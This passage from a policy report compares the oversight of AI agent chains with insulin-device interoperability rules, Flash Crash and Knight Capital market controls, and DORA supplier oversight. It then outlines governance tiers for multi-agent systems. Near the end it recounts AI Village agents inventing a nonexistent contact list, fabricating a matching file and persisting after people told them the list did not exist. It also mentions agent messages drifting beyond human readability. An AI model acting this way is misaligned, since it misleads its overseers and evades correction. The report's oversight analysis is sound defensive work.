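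A firm could try to measure an agent's failure rate instead. To be 95% confident that its dangerous error rate is below 1 in 100,000 payments, the firm would need about 300,000 test payments without a dangerous error. A new version of the model would require another 300,000. The result would apply only to payments like those in the test, and a forger would look for kinds of payment the test did not cover. Under the FAA's definition, a second agent built on the same model would not count as an independent check until someone showed that the two agents' errors were unrelated.

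Aviation does not assign failure rates to design mistakes in ordinary software either. Manufacturers rely on development assurance, a planned series of reviews and tests meant to find and correct such mistakes. This could work for the simpler parts of an agent system. For instance, the furniture maker could use a short conventional program to block any payment whose account number doesn't match the ledger, a kind of check that MCAS did not have on its sensor. Developers could trace and test the program thoroughly, and it would limit the damage whatever the agents did.

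Zietsman would apply a rule from aviation to the written instructions that govern an agent. The rule comes from DO-330, a standard for the tools used to build and test aviation software. Under DO-330, a tool's approval lapses when the tool or its surroundings change, unless the user shows that the change doesn't matter. An agent's instructions would similarly state which changes invalidate them, such as a new model or data source. This is a sensible way to deal with tools that change after approval, provided someone detects the change. But an agent may not follow even complete instructions, and Zietsman is promoting his own framework for writing them. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards group, was aiming to finish the first dedicated standard for AI in aviation in December 2026.

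## Automated insulin dosing: approving parts that are made to be combined

Boeing assembled the whole 737 MAX, so it was responsible for how the parts worked together. A person with type 1 diabetes may wear a glucose sensor from one company and an insulin pump from another, while software from a third sets the dose. In 2018 and 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a way for each maker to get its part approved separately, for use with any others that meet set requirements. By then, patients had been connecting such parts with home-built software for about five years.

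### How the three parts work together

In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Patients have to take insulin, and too much can kill them. A continuous glucose monitor uses a small sensor under the skin to estimate glucose from the fluid around the cells. An insulin pump delivers insulin through a thin tube, as a steady background flow and as larger single doses for meals or to correct high glucose. The controller is software, on a phone or inside the pump, that reads the sensor's values and sends instructions to the pump.

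In its simplest form, the calculation for a correction is

dose = (glucose − target) / sensitivity,

where sensitivity is how far one unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose. If one unit lowers it by 50 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), a patient at 210 with a target of 110 needs two units. Real controllers also predict where glucose is heading and allow for insulin that is still working. Most patients aim to stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

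### Patients connected the parts first

For years, makers of sensors and pumps locked each device's data inside it. O'Donnell and Quigley (2026), in *Transformations in Diabetes Care*, describe how patients and their families worked around this. O'Donnell belongs to the movement they describe. In 2013, Dana Lewis, Scott Leibrand and others wrote a program that read a sensor and adjusted a pump automatically, and later published the code for anyone to use.

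Another patient-built controller, Loop, followed in 2015. It originally relied on Medtronic pumps that accepted unsecured radio commands, according to *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021). Patients could automate their dosing only because of a security weakness that a stranger could, in principle, also have used.

Nobody knows exactly how many people used these systems. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* puts the number at about 1,500 in 2019 for the three main ones. Lum and colleagues estimate that Loop alone had up to 9,000 users in early 2020, based on orders for a radio unit it needed, though some people may have bought more than one. O'Donnell and Quigley cite over 10,000 users worldwide. Because no company sold the complete system, regulators had no customer list they could use to count users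 or warn them of a fault.

Lum and colleagues followed 558 new Loop users for six months, and their average time in the target range rose from 67% to 73%. Severe low-glucose episodes, in which a person needs someone else's help, fell from 181 to 18.7 per 100 person-years. This tenfold drop probably overstates the benefit, because the study had no control group and the earlier rate came from participants' memories, whereas the researchers reviewed each later episode. The participants were also unusually well off, with 70% of those who gave their income reporting $100,000 or more a year.

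A randomised trial provides firmer evidence. *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) randomly assigned 97 patients to use either a patient-built controller or a pump and sensor without automated dosing. After 24 weeks, patients using the controller had their glucose in the target range for 14 percentage points more of the day than the other group, or about 3 hours 21 minutes. Lewis had helped create the software, but random assignment makes a difference this large hard to dismiss.

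Neither group had a severe low, but the trial was too small to say much about rare harm. The 44 people using the controller contributed about 20 person-years. When researchers see no events in 20 person-years, the true rate could still be as high as

3 / 20 = 0.15 per person-year,

or 15 per 100 person-years, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### A warning after one overdose

In May 2019, the FDA warned patients against using unauthorised diabetes devices and against combining devices that were not intended to work together. It had received a report that one patient needed medical attention after an insulin overdose. *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reported that the patient survived, and that the agency had generally approved the components of do-it-yourself systems individually but had not tested them together.

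The fault seems to have begun between the sensor and the controller. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019), the patient used an unauthorised device that converted the electronic signal from an authorised sensor into a glucose value with its own algorithm. The controller then used a value that the sensor's maker had never checked.

A single report can't show how often this happened or whether home-built systems were more dangerous than injecting by hand, but this one does show why separate approvals were not enough. A warning also has little effect where patients have no approved alternative. *Initiation of Hybrid Closed‐Loop Artificial Pancreas System Improves Glycemic Control* reports that none of the main commercial systems is sold in China, so patients and hospitals that want automated dosing have to use patient-built ones.

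### A device class for each part

US law puts any new type of medical device in the highest-risk class, which requires full approval. A maker can ask the FDA to place the device in the middle-risk class instead, subject to "special controls". Later makers of the same type of device can then use a shorter procedure, called a 510(k), which only requires them to show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

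The FDA used this route three times. It created the sensor class in March 2018 at Dexcom's request, then the pump class in February 2019 and the controller class in December 2019 at Tandem Diabetes Care's request. After the second decision, the nonprofit Tidepool, which was preparing its own version of Loop, pointed out that patients still could not combine approved parts until the FDA also approved a controller.

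The table summarises the requirements in FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022), *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) and *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). The section numbers refer to Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

| Requirement | Sensor (862.1355) | Pump (880.5730) | Controller (862.1356) |
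|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Fixed limits on error, compared with laboratory blood tests | Delivers doses as accurately as its maker specifies, under realistic conditions | Clinical data that the FDA accepts; specifications for the sensors and pumps it may use |
| Communication | Secure, reliable readings in real time | Secure pairing; shares its status; a process for giving other makers its interface specification | The same as the pump |
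| Logging | None | Every delivery, command, confirmation, malfunction, alarm and lost connection | Commands, confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections |
| Faults | No gaps long enough to disrupt connected devices; no use of expired sensors | Detects blockages; stays safe if data is out of bounds or the connection fails | Stays safe if data is out of bounds or the connection fails |

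Only the sensor class sets numerical limits. For readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL, for example, a maker must show with 95% confidence that more than 70% are within 15% of the laboratory value and more than 99% are within 40%. The class also limits how often a sensor may show glucose rising when it is falling quickly. A controller's maker can therefore design for a known range of errors without knowing which company's sensor a patient will wear.

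The controller connects the sensor to the pump. It may take readings only from sensors cleared under the first class and send commands only to pumps cleared under the second, unless the FDA decides that another type is suitable.

Four sensors, three controllers and four pumps can be combined into 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 systems, but the regulator has to approve only the 11 parts. Approval doesn't guarantee that any two parts will work together. The makers still have to test 24 connections, because each controller has to work with each sensor and each pump. A controller's label must also list the devices and configurations that patients can use.

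### One wrong reading

Suppose a patient's glucose is 100 mg/dL but the sensor reports 190. With a target of 110 and a sensitivity of 50, the simple formula gives (190 − 110) / 50 = 1.6 units. That much insulin would lower the patient's true glucose by 80, to a life-threatening 20 mg/dL. But a controller that recalculates every five minutes could cut back if the next reading were correct, so an error lasting an hour is much more dangerous than a momentary one.

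The sensor's accuracy limits make such an error rare but do not rule it out. For readings above 180, more than 99% must be within 40% of the true value, and this one is 90% too high. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, so an error rate just under 1% could mean two or three large errors a day. The rule is stricter about the most dangerous errors, and requires that the sensor never read above 180 in the maker's clinical study while a patient's glucose is below 70.

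The controller must safely handle data outside its specified bounds. This requirement would catch a glucose reading of 2,000, but not an incorrect reading of 190, which is plausible. The maker must also identify the system's hazards and show that it has controlled each one, which gives better protection. It could do this by capping doses or having the controller ignore sudden jumps in the readings. The pump is in the same position as the bank in the invoice example, because it receives a properly formed command for an ordinary amount from a controller it has paired with.

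The regulation requires the controller's maker to have a plan, before approval, that divides complaints, investigations and incident reports among the makers of the connected devices. It does not name the company that must investigate if the patient is harmed. Here the sensor's maker would be the obvious one to examine the sensor, and the pump's log would largely clear the pump by showing that it delivered 1.6 units as instructed. OpenAI and Hugging Face had no such plan when an agent crossed from one company's systems into the other's.

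However, the controller's minimum log does not include the glucose readings it receives, and the sensor class requires no log. A maker that recorded only the minimum would have the command for 1.6 units but not the glucose reading of 190 that caused it. Most makers probably keep the readings anyway, because the controller needs recent ones to make predictions.

A missing reading is easier to handle than a wrong one. According to Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA records, after 20 minutes without sensor data the Omnipod 5 system gives no more than the patient's preprogrammed background insulin until a valid reading arrives.

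Sensors can be inaccurate in people who take hydroxyurea, a drug for cancer and sickle cell disease. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for a controller called DEKA Loop warns that this could lead to an overdose of insulin. Makers of this class of sensor must test for interfering substances, but the safeguard for hydroxyurea is an instruction not to use the controller while taking the drug, and this works only if the patient or doctor reads the instruction.

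### What reached patients

Omnipod 5 shows that the method can work across competing companies. The FDA cleared its pump and controller separately, and patients can use the system with sensors from Dexcom or Abbott. In August 2025, Medtronic got its SmartGuard controller cleared by comparing it with a rival product, Tandem's Control-IQ (FDA, 2025).

Patient-built software took longer. Tidepool set out in 2018 to take Loop through the FDA's process. The review ran from December 17, 2020, to January 23, 2023, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) K203689*. When Tidepool announced the clearance, patients could not yet use the controller because Tidepool had no approved pump to pair with it. DiabetesWise's *Tidepool Loop* reports that Medtronic and Tidepool had abandoned a joint pump project, and that the maker of Omnipod was putting all its resources into its own system.

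Tidepool's controller reached the market through a newcomer, the engineering company DEKA, which rewrote it to run inside its own pump, sold as Twiist. To show that the two versions behaved alike, DEKA ran both through about a million simulated days and got equivalent results on 99.76% of them. It traced the different outcomes on the other 2,400 or so days to tiny rounding differences that occasionally pushed a number across a threshold. The FDA accepted this explanation but said it would order a study of patients after launch, because it was still uncertain how the controller would perform in a wider population.

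The FDA decided on each of the three classes 108 to 151 days after receiving a request, so slow procedure accounts for little of the six years between the first home-built system and the last class. Patients had already shown that the parts could work together, but the field still lacked safety evidence that a regulator could use and companies willing to open their devices to competitors. The lack of willing companies outlasted the new rules, which require a maker to have a process for sharing its interface specification but not to accept every partner.

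Some failures still arise in the connections between components. Two patients in the trial by Burnside and colleagues withdrew because of connectivity problems. When the FDA approved the first controller, it cautioned that lost communication could lead to incorrect dosing, according to Health Data Management's *FDA clears interoperable automated glycemic controller*. In 2024, Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that crashed repeatedly. The crashes caused excessive Bluetooth traffic that drained the pump's battery and could stop insulin delivery, even if every reading and command was correct.

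### Approving changes in advance

A clearance covers the version of a product that its maker submitted, but software changes often. When Omnipod 5's maker wanted to offer a lower glucose target of 100 mg/dL, it had to go back to the FDA. The company did not need a new clinical study. According to Innolitics, the evidence came from 125 simulated patients and the records of 32,332 real users.

A predetermined change control plan lets a maker get permission for such changes before making them. Jha, in *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, lists its three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. A controller's maker might, for instance, propose to add new sensors and specify the simulations that each must pass. If the FDA agrees to the plan, the maker does not have to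 ask again before adding a sensor that passes. A change that is outside the plan or that fails its tests needs a new submission (Ballard Spahr, 2025).

The FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) traces the idea from a 2019 discussion paper on AI software to a statute that Congress passed in December 2022. The FDA issued its guidance for AI-enabled devices in August 2025.

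Makers of insulin controllers have begun to use these plans. The FDA authorised one for a Tandem controller in May 2025 (FDA, 2025) and another for SmartGuard that August. Medtronic still needed a new clearance in January 2026 to extend SmartGuard to adults with type 2 diabetes (FDA, 2026). This is how the system should work, since a major change in a device's intended use requires a new review even if the software hardly changes.

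Such a plan clearly improves on the silent changes that Kraishan found in the MCP registry, because the maker must commit to its tests before knowing the results. It works less well when two connected parts change under separate plans. Suppose a sensor's errors used to be random, but after an update it always reads 10% too high. It could still meet every accuracy limit. But at a true glucose of 150 it would report 165, and the simple formula would give 1.1 units instead of 0.8, almost 40% too much. The controller's maker would discover this only by testing again with the updated sensor. Omnipod 5's maker ran such tests when sensor specifications changed, according to Innolitics' *SmartAdjust(TM) technology*.

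### Where approval by interface would work

The method suits insulin dosing because the task is narrow and a laboratory can measure the error. A controller's main output is an amount of insulin, and researchers can count the hours a patient spends with blood glucose in the target range. Even so, the approved uses do not cover everyone with diabetes. DEKA Loop is not for patients who are pregnant, on dialysis or critically ill, and its maker had not tested it in people who take several other common diabetes drugs.

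Having only three types of part also helps. A small departure from those types can require new rules. Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1357* describes an implanted glucose sensor that also contains a steroid drug, and the FDA gave the sensor its own classification.

Some of the tools that AI agents use would fit this model. A ledger lookup that returns a supplier's bank account has a right answer, so a standards body could set a maximum error rate, require a log of every answer and specify what the tool must do when it finds two accounts for one supplier. The furniture maker could then choose any ledger that met the standard. A tool that ranks job applicants is much harder to specify, because no equivalent of a laboratory blood test identifies the best candidate. A general-purpose agent may use both tools, along with others that nobody had thought of when the standard was written.

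## Financial markets: order limits, a shared record and oversight of suppliers

The label on an insulin controller lists the devices that patients may connect to it, but nobody could write such a list for a stock market, where thousands of firms run trading programs that react to one another's orders. On May 6, 2010, US share prices dropped 5 to 6% in under five minutes and recovered most of that loss within half an hour, although no news explained either move. US regulators brought in limits on orders, automatic pauses and a shared record of trading. The order limits were fully in force 19 months after the crash, but the shared record took 14 years.

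### The crash of May 6, 2010

The fall was centred on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates shares. Their staffs released joint findings on September 30, 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the main account at length in *The Flash Crash*.

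Prices had been falling all day. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual-fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against losses on shares it owned. Each minute, the program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. It finished in about 20 minutes, although according to the joint report the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

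High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and hold only small positions, were among the first buyers. They soon began to pass contracts back and forth among themselves, which increased the volume and therefore the rate at which the fund sold. If the market traded V contracts in one minute, the program aimed to sell

0.09 × V

in the next. At a volume of 10,000 it would sell 900 contracts, and at 50,000 it would sell 4,500, even if the additional volume consisted of the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. In one 14-second period, the joint report found, high-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

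By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

The pause didn't apply to the stock exchanges, where many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and was back above $39 a minute later. Some of these trades used stub quotes, unrealistic prices that market makers posted because they had to quote a price. By 3:08 most prices were close to their earlier levels.

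The events in this account did not require anyone to break a rule. The fund's program sold at the rate its users had set, and the high-frequency traders kept their positions small, as they did every day. The futures exchange could stop trading only in its own market, and no regulator could watch orders for both futures and shares in real time.

### The dispute over the cause

Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded as prices fell. Together with other short-term intermediaries, they never held more than 6,000 contracts net, less than a tenth of what the fund was selling. On this evidence, they did not start the crash, but they would not have absorbed the sale either. The study is not fully independent of the official account, because the regulators drew on an early version of it.

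Nanex, a market-data company, disputed the fund's role. According to the summary of its analysis in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), the fund's program waited for buyers to come to it and made most of its sales after the market had reached its low. The joint report's figures are consistent with the claim about timing, since 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold at 2:45. But the 35,000 already sold were nearly six times the most that the intermediaries held. In another article called *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen used the fund's trading records and found that half of its orders were market orders, which accept the best price available, so the program did not simply wait.

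Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on the links between markets. Normally, traders buy a security where it is cheaper and sell it where it is more expensive, which gives a seller in one market access to buyers in all of them. This trading broke down shortly before the crash, leaving the fund with only the buyers in the futures market. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the fund lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million as a result. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen calls the fund a victim and writes that the true cause of the crash is still unknown.

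In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means trying to move the price by placing orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his orders made up 20 to 29% of all E-mini sell orders before he cancelled them at 2:40 Eastern time. He received a year of home detention after giving prosecutors extraordinary help, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

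Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They found that orders several steps away from the current price, as his were, had little or no effect on later prices. His admission doesn't settle the matter, because a defendant who wants a lenient sentence has good reason to accept the government's account. Aldrich and colleagues think the fund's sale, combined with the nervous market, is enough to explain the crash. They also found that reports of trades in a large index fund were arriving up to 90 seconds late, and that prices recovered just after the data feed began to mark the reports as late. They don't know whether the delay was a cause or a symptom of the crash.

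Nobody can rerun the day of the Flash Crash, and researchers do not have the trading programs' code. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* argues that the more important point is how complex and tightly connected the markets had become. This view was practical for regulators because they could limit orders and pause trading without first deciding who was to blame.

### Checking orders at the gateway

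Only registered brokers can send orders directly to a US stock exchange. By 2010, some let customers use their access codes without checking the orders, a practice known as naked access. In SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the agency worked out what a faulty program could do. If it placed 1,000 orders a second for 300 shares at $20 each, and nobody noticed for two minutes, the total would be

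1,000 × 120 × 300 × $20 = $720 million.

The market access rule ended the practice. A broker must block any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance. It must also block orders that appear to have the wrong price or size, or to be duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself and can't rely on a customer's promise to run them. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

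The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010, before the crash, and adopted it that November. Most of it applied from July 2011, and the credit and capital limits applied from the end of November 2011. The work went quickly partly because brokers were already legally responsible for every trade made under their codes, and each could install its own checks without waiting for competitors.

The rule would probably not have stopped the crash. The fund wanted to make the sale and could afford it, so its orders would have stayed within the limits. The rule also does not cover futures, only shares and options. The CFTC proposed detailed controls for automated futures trading in 2015, but withdrew them in 2020 and adopted broad principles for exchanges instead.

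### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

About a year after most of the rule took effect, a runaway program of the kind it was meant to stop appeared at Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg was part of the order router, the software that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. It used a counter to determine when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg.

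In July 2012, Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was about to start. The code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician installed the new code on seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened on August 1, the switch started Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders for purchases and sales that Knight had already completed.

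In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million. Other investors were affected too. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

| What the SEC found missing | What happened |
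|---|---|
| A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | Another part of Knight's system had recorded the customers' orders as complete, but the router did not receive that information |
| A firm-wide capital limit that could block orders | The account collecting the trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop anything |
| A second person to check the installation | Nobody noticed the eighth server |
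| Error messages that staff had to act on | The system sent 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, and nobody acted on them |
| Instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system | Staff removed the new code from the seven good servers, which started Power Peg on those as well |

The missing link to the capital limit was probably the most costly. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by

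($3.5 billion + $3.15 billion) / 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million per second.

An automatic stop at $2 million would have halted the router in about a second. A limit that low might have interrupted normal business, because the account also held other kinds of trades, but even a $100 million limit would have halted the router in about 40 seconds.

Knight had reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that it complied with the rule. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. It did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used leftover test data by mistake. Knight fixed that problem without considering whether other systems could send bad orders.

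Knight paid a $12 million penalty in October 2013, in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under the rule. The penalty was far smaller than the loss, and Knight already had a strong financial reason to prevent such an accident, so costs falling on the wrong party explain little here. For the first year, the rule relied heavily on brokers to judge their own controls, and Knight misjudged its own.

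Limits can also fail because people override them. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. UK regulators found that the bank's automatic blocks stopped $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a pop-up with 711 warnings, and a trading program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. The regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024.

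### Pausing the whole market

A gateway check covers one broker's orders, while price bands and trading halts apply to everyone, so they can stop a fall even when every broker's orders are within its limits. In 2010 the exchanges had no common system of bands or halts for individual shares. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share during sharp moves, but orders could go to other exchanges that kept trading normally.

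Within five weeks of the crash, the SEC approved a trial rule that stopped trading in a large company's shares on every exchange for five minutes if their price moved 10% in five minutes. The SEC also banned stub quotes, starting December 6, 2010, as WatersTechnology's *SEC Bans Stub Quotes* reported.

Price bands replaced the trial in stages from April 2013. The system takes a share's average price R over the previous five minutes and, for most large companies, prevents trades outside the range

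0.95 × R to 1.05 × R.

If the share's average price is $40, the bottom of the band is $38, and nobody can sell the share for less. If trading stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading in it everywhere for five minutes. Separate halts stop all US share trading when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close. The old thresholds started at 10% and did not stop trading on May 6, but a 7% threshold would have. Exchanges used the new halts four times in March 2020.

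Pauses can also cause problems. On August 24, 2015, exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. When some of the shares in a basket are not trading, the fund is hard to value, and the traders who usually keep its price in line tend to withdraw. An SEC advisory committee reviewed the events in February 2016 as part of work to refine the controls. If Menkveld and Yueshen are right about the importance of links between markets, badly coordinated pauses could cause some of the damage they are meant to prevent.

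### Fourteen years to build a shared record

Regulators needed almost five months to reconstruct an event that lasted less than an hour, because each market kept its own records. The SEC responded with the consolidated audit trail, a database of every order in US shares and listed options. Each broker and exchange reports when it receives, changes, forwards, cancels or completes an order. The database links these reports so that investigators can follow an order from the customer to the final trade, even when it passes through several firms.

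| Step | Date | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| SEC proposes the database | May 2010 | 3 weeks |
| SEC adopts the rule | July 2012 | 2 years |
| SEC approves the exchanges' joint plan | November 2016 | 6½ years |
| Brokers begin reporting | June 2020 | 10 years |
| Customer records fully in operation | May 2024 | 14 years |

The rulemaking took about two years. Nearly all of the remaining delay came from getting the owners of separate systems to build one together, which makes this the clearest example so far of delay caused by divided ownership. The exchanges, which compete with one another, had to write the plan jointly, choose a contractor and agree on how to split the cost. They replaced the first contractor in 2019 after it missed deadlines.

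The database also became more expensive to run. In the 2016 plan, the exchanges expected to spend $36.5 million to $55 million a year on it, but the 2025 budget was about $250 million, not including brokers' own reporting costs. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding arrangement that let exchanges pass their whole share to brokers. A trade group and the trading firm Citadel Securities sued, and a federal appeals court threw out the arrangement in July 2025. At the start of 2026, the SEC was reviewing both the funding and the scope of the database.

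The privacy dispute is over a government-ordered record of what millions of people buy and sell, which would also be a valuable target for hackers. The SEC dropped Social Security numbers from the plan in 2020. In February 2025, nine months after the customer records were complete, it stopped requiring names, addresses and birth years for most individual Americans. Investigators can still follow a customer's trades under a code and ask the broker for the name, so the change seems a reasonable compromise. It did not end a lawsuit that investors filed in Texas in 2024, in which they argue that the collection is a search without a warrant.

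Even a complete audit trail would have left a large gap in the record of May 6, because it does not cover futures and so would have omitted the fund's E-mini sale. Firms also have until the next morning to report, so the database can help explain a crash but not stop one.

### Suppliers that many firms share

Brokers and banks also depend on technology companies that financial regulators traditionally could not inspect. If hundreds of banks use the same cloud provider, one fault can affect them all, even if each bank has a sound contract. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) addresses this. The European Commission proposed it in September 2020, and it has applied since January 2025.

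Under DORA, every financial firm must keep a register of its technology contracts. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets combine the registers to find suppliers whose failure would affect many firms and that would be hard to replace. On November 18, 2025, they designated the first 19 critical providers. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Oracle, IBM, SAP, Bloomberg, Accenture, Deutsche Telekom and the data-centre company Equinix. None of the 19 is mainly an AI model developer, though Amazon, Google and Microsoft also supply models.

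One of the authorities leads the oversight of each provider. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, for example to security or to the use of subcontractors. If a provider withholds information or refuses an inspection, the authority can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, could be fined up to €1 million a day.

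The authority cannot order a provider to follow its recommendations. The provider has 60 days to accept them or explain its refusal, and the authority can make a refusal public. As a last resort, national regulators can then order the financial firms they supervise to suspend or end their use of the service. This threat is severe but hard to carry out, because forcing many banks off a shared cloud at short notice could cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent. The authority's powers to gather information are likely to matter more in practice, because they let it see dependencies that no single bank could discover from its own contracts.

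Britain has had a similar power since January 2025. A year later, Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the government had not designated any suppliers, and called for stress tests of how the financial system would cope with a shock involving AI.

### Payments are the closest parallel for agents

Trading was easier to control than most work by AI agents will be. Every order has to pass through a registered broker, so regulators had a limited number of places to require checks. Every market also produces a price, and a rule about how fast that price may move is enough to trigger a pause in trading. An agent can use a tool on the open web without going through a registered firm, and no common measure would show that a chain of agents is going wrong.

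Agents that make payments are the exception, because the money normally passes through a bank or card network. The furniture maker's bank could limit how much the payments agent sends each hour to accounts it has never paid before. The firm could also compare payments with approved invoices, much as Knight should have compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. These checks would stop an agent that paid one invoice a thousand times, but not the payment of the forged €18,400 invoice, which, like the fund's sale in 2010, is a single instruction of an acceptable size from an authorised customer.

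Financial authorities have so far mostly asked each firm to control its own agents. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises US brokers, warned in its oversight report for 2026 that agents might act beyond what their users intended and that their multi-step decisions could be hard to audit. It suggested that brokers restrict what agents can do and track their actions. In January 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a review of how AI, including agents that act for consumers, could change retail finance.

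*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes controls beside each AI model, a second set for the whole firm, and independent audits. Regulators would also run their own agents, which would read anonymised data from many institutions and look for collusion or signs of instability. These agents would fill the gap between a broker's checks, which are immediate but cover one firm, and the audit trail, which covers many firms but arrives a day late. Building the software may well be easier than getting firms to agree on what their agents report and who pays for it. The same questions held up the audit trail, even though orders and trades are far more uniform than the actions of AI agents.

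## Proposals for overseeing chains of agents

A chain of AI agents may have no equivalent of the registered broker, so the possible checks depend on who governs its agents. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, distinguish three tiers: singular governance, where one organisation controls every agent; federated governance, where several organisations follow shared rules that they negotiate or accept from a platform; and open environments, where there is no common authority. The furniture maker's payment chain is federated because its accounts agent hands work to another company's agent under a contract.

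The researchers examine four tasks at each of these tiers. Attribution means finding out which agent caused an outcome and who answers for it. Authorisation means ensuring each agent acts only with permission. Oversight means people can follow what the agents do and intervene. Evaluation means testing whether the system is fit for its purpose, before and during use.

| | One organisation | Several under shared rules | Open environment |
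|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Many agents hold parts of the record, but one firm can collect them | Each firm's log stops at its own boundary | Many agents have no identity that others can verify |
| Authorisation | An agent may act on a request that nobody approved | A mistaken deal binds another firm and is hard to reverse | Nobody can order a stranger's agent to stop |
| Oversight | Agents act faster than people can review | No firm can observe a pattern that runs across all of them | Agents' messages may drift into forms that people can't read |
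| Evaluation | The firm has to test the whole system, not just each agent | No firm can test the others' agents by itself | The other agents are unknown and keep changing |
| Who can act | The organisation | Each firm for its own agents, and the group or platform for the rest | Each firm for its own agents; the rest needs voluntary cooperation |

A company can move to a different tier without deciding to. If it builds a service agent for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the system now includes an agent the company doesn't control.

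### When one organisation governs every agent

A company that controls all its agents can start by assigning an identifier to every running copy, not just to the product, because copies of the same agent may be doing different jobs. It links each identifier to a named person who answers for that agent. The agent gets its own credentials instead of borrowing an employee's login, and the company records every action and handover under the identifier. If a customer receives the wrong refund, an investigator can find out which copy issued it, which agent requested it and who was supposed to supervise each agent.

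Reid and colleagues say mature standards already exist for tracing an agent to a responsible person. A company that can't do this has usually let several people share an account or failed to record whose task the agent was doing. But even a complete record may not reveal a faulty step, as in the lending example, where every agent passed its own check. The researchers suggest deciding in advance who is accountable for the whole process, so that responsibility doesn't depend on finding one agent to blame.

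Records of origin are useful for shared files too. In the AI Village, a public experiment run by the nonprofit Sage, AI agents share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, one agent referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Another agent, asked to find it, created an empty file with a matching name, and the others treated the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The mistake spread even though the agents in the experiment were built on models from several companies. A label showing who had created the file, and from what source, would have distinguished it from a real one.

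For delegation, the main proposal is that authority can only shrink at each handover. An agent may pass on some or all of its permissions but can never grant more than it has. If P₀ is the set of things an employee may do, P₁ the set that the employee's agent may do and P₂ the set that a second agent may do for the first, then

P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀.
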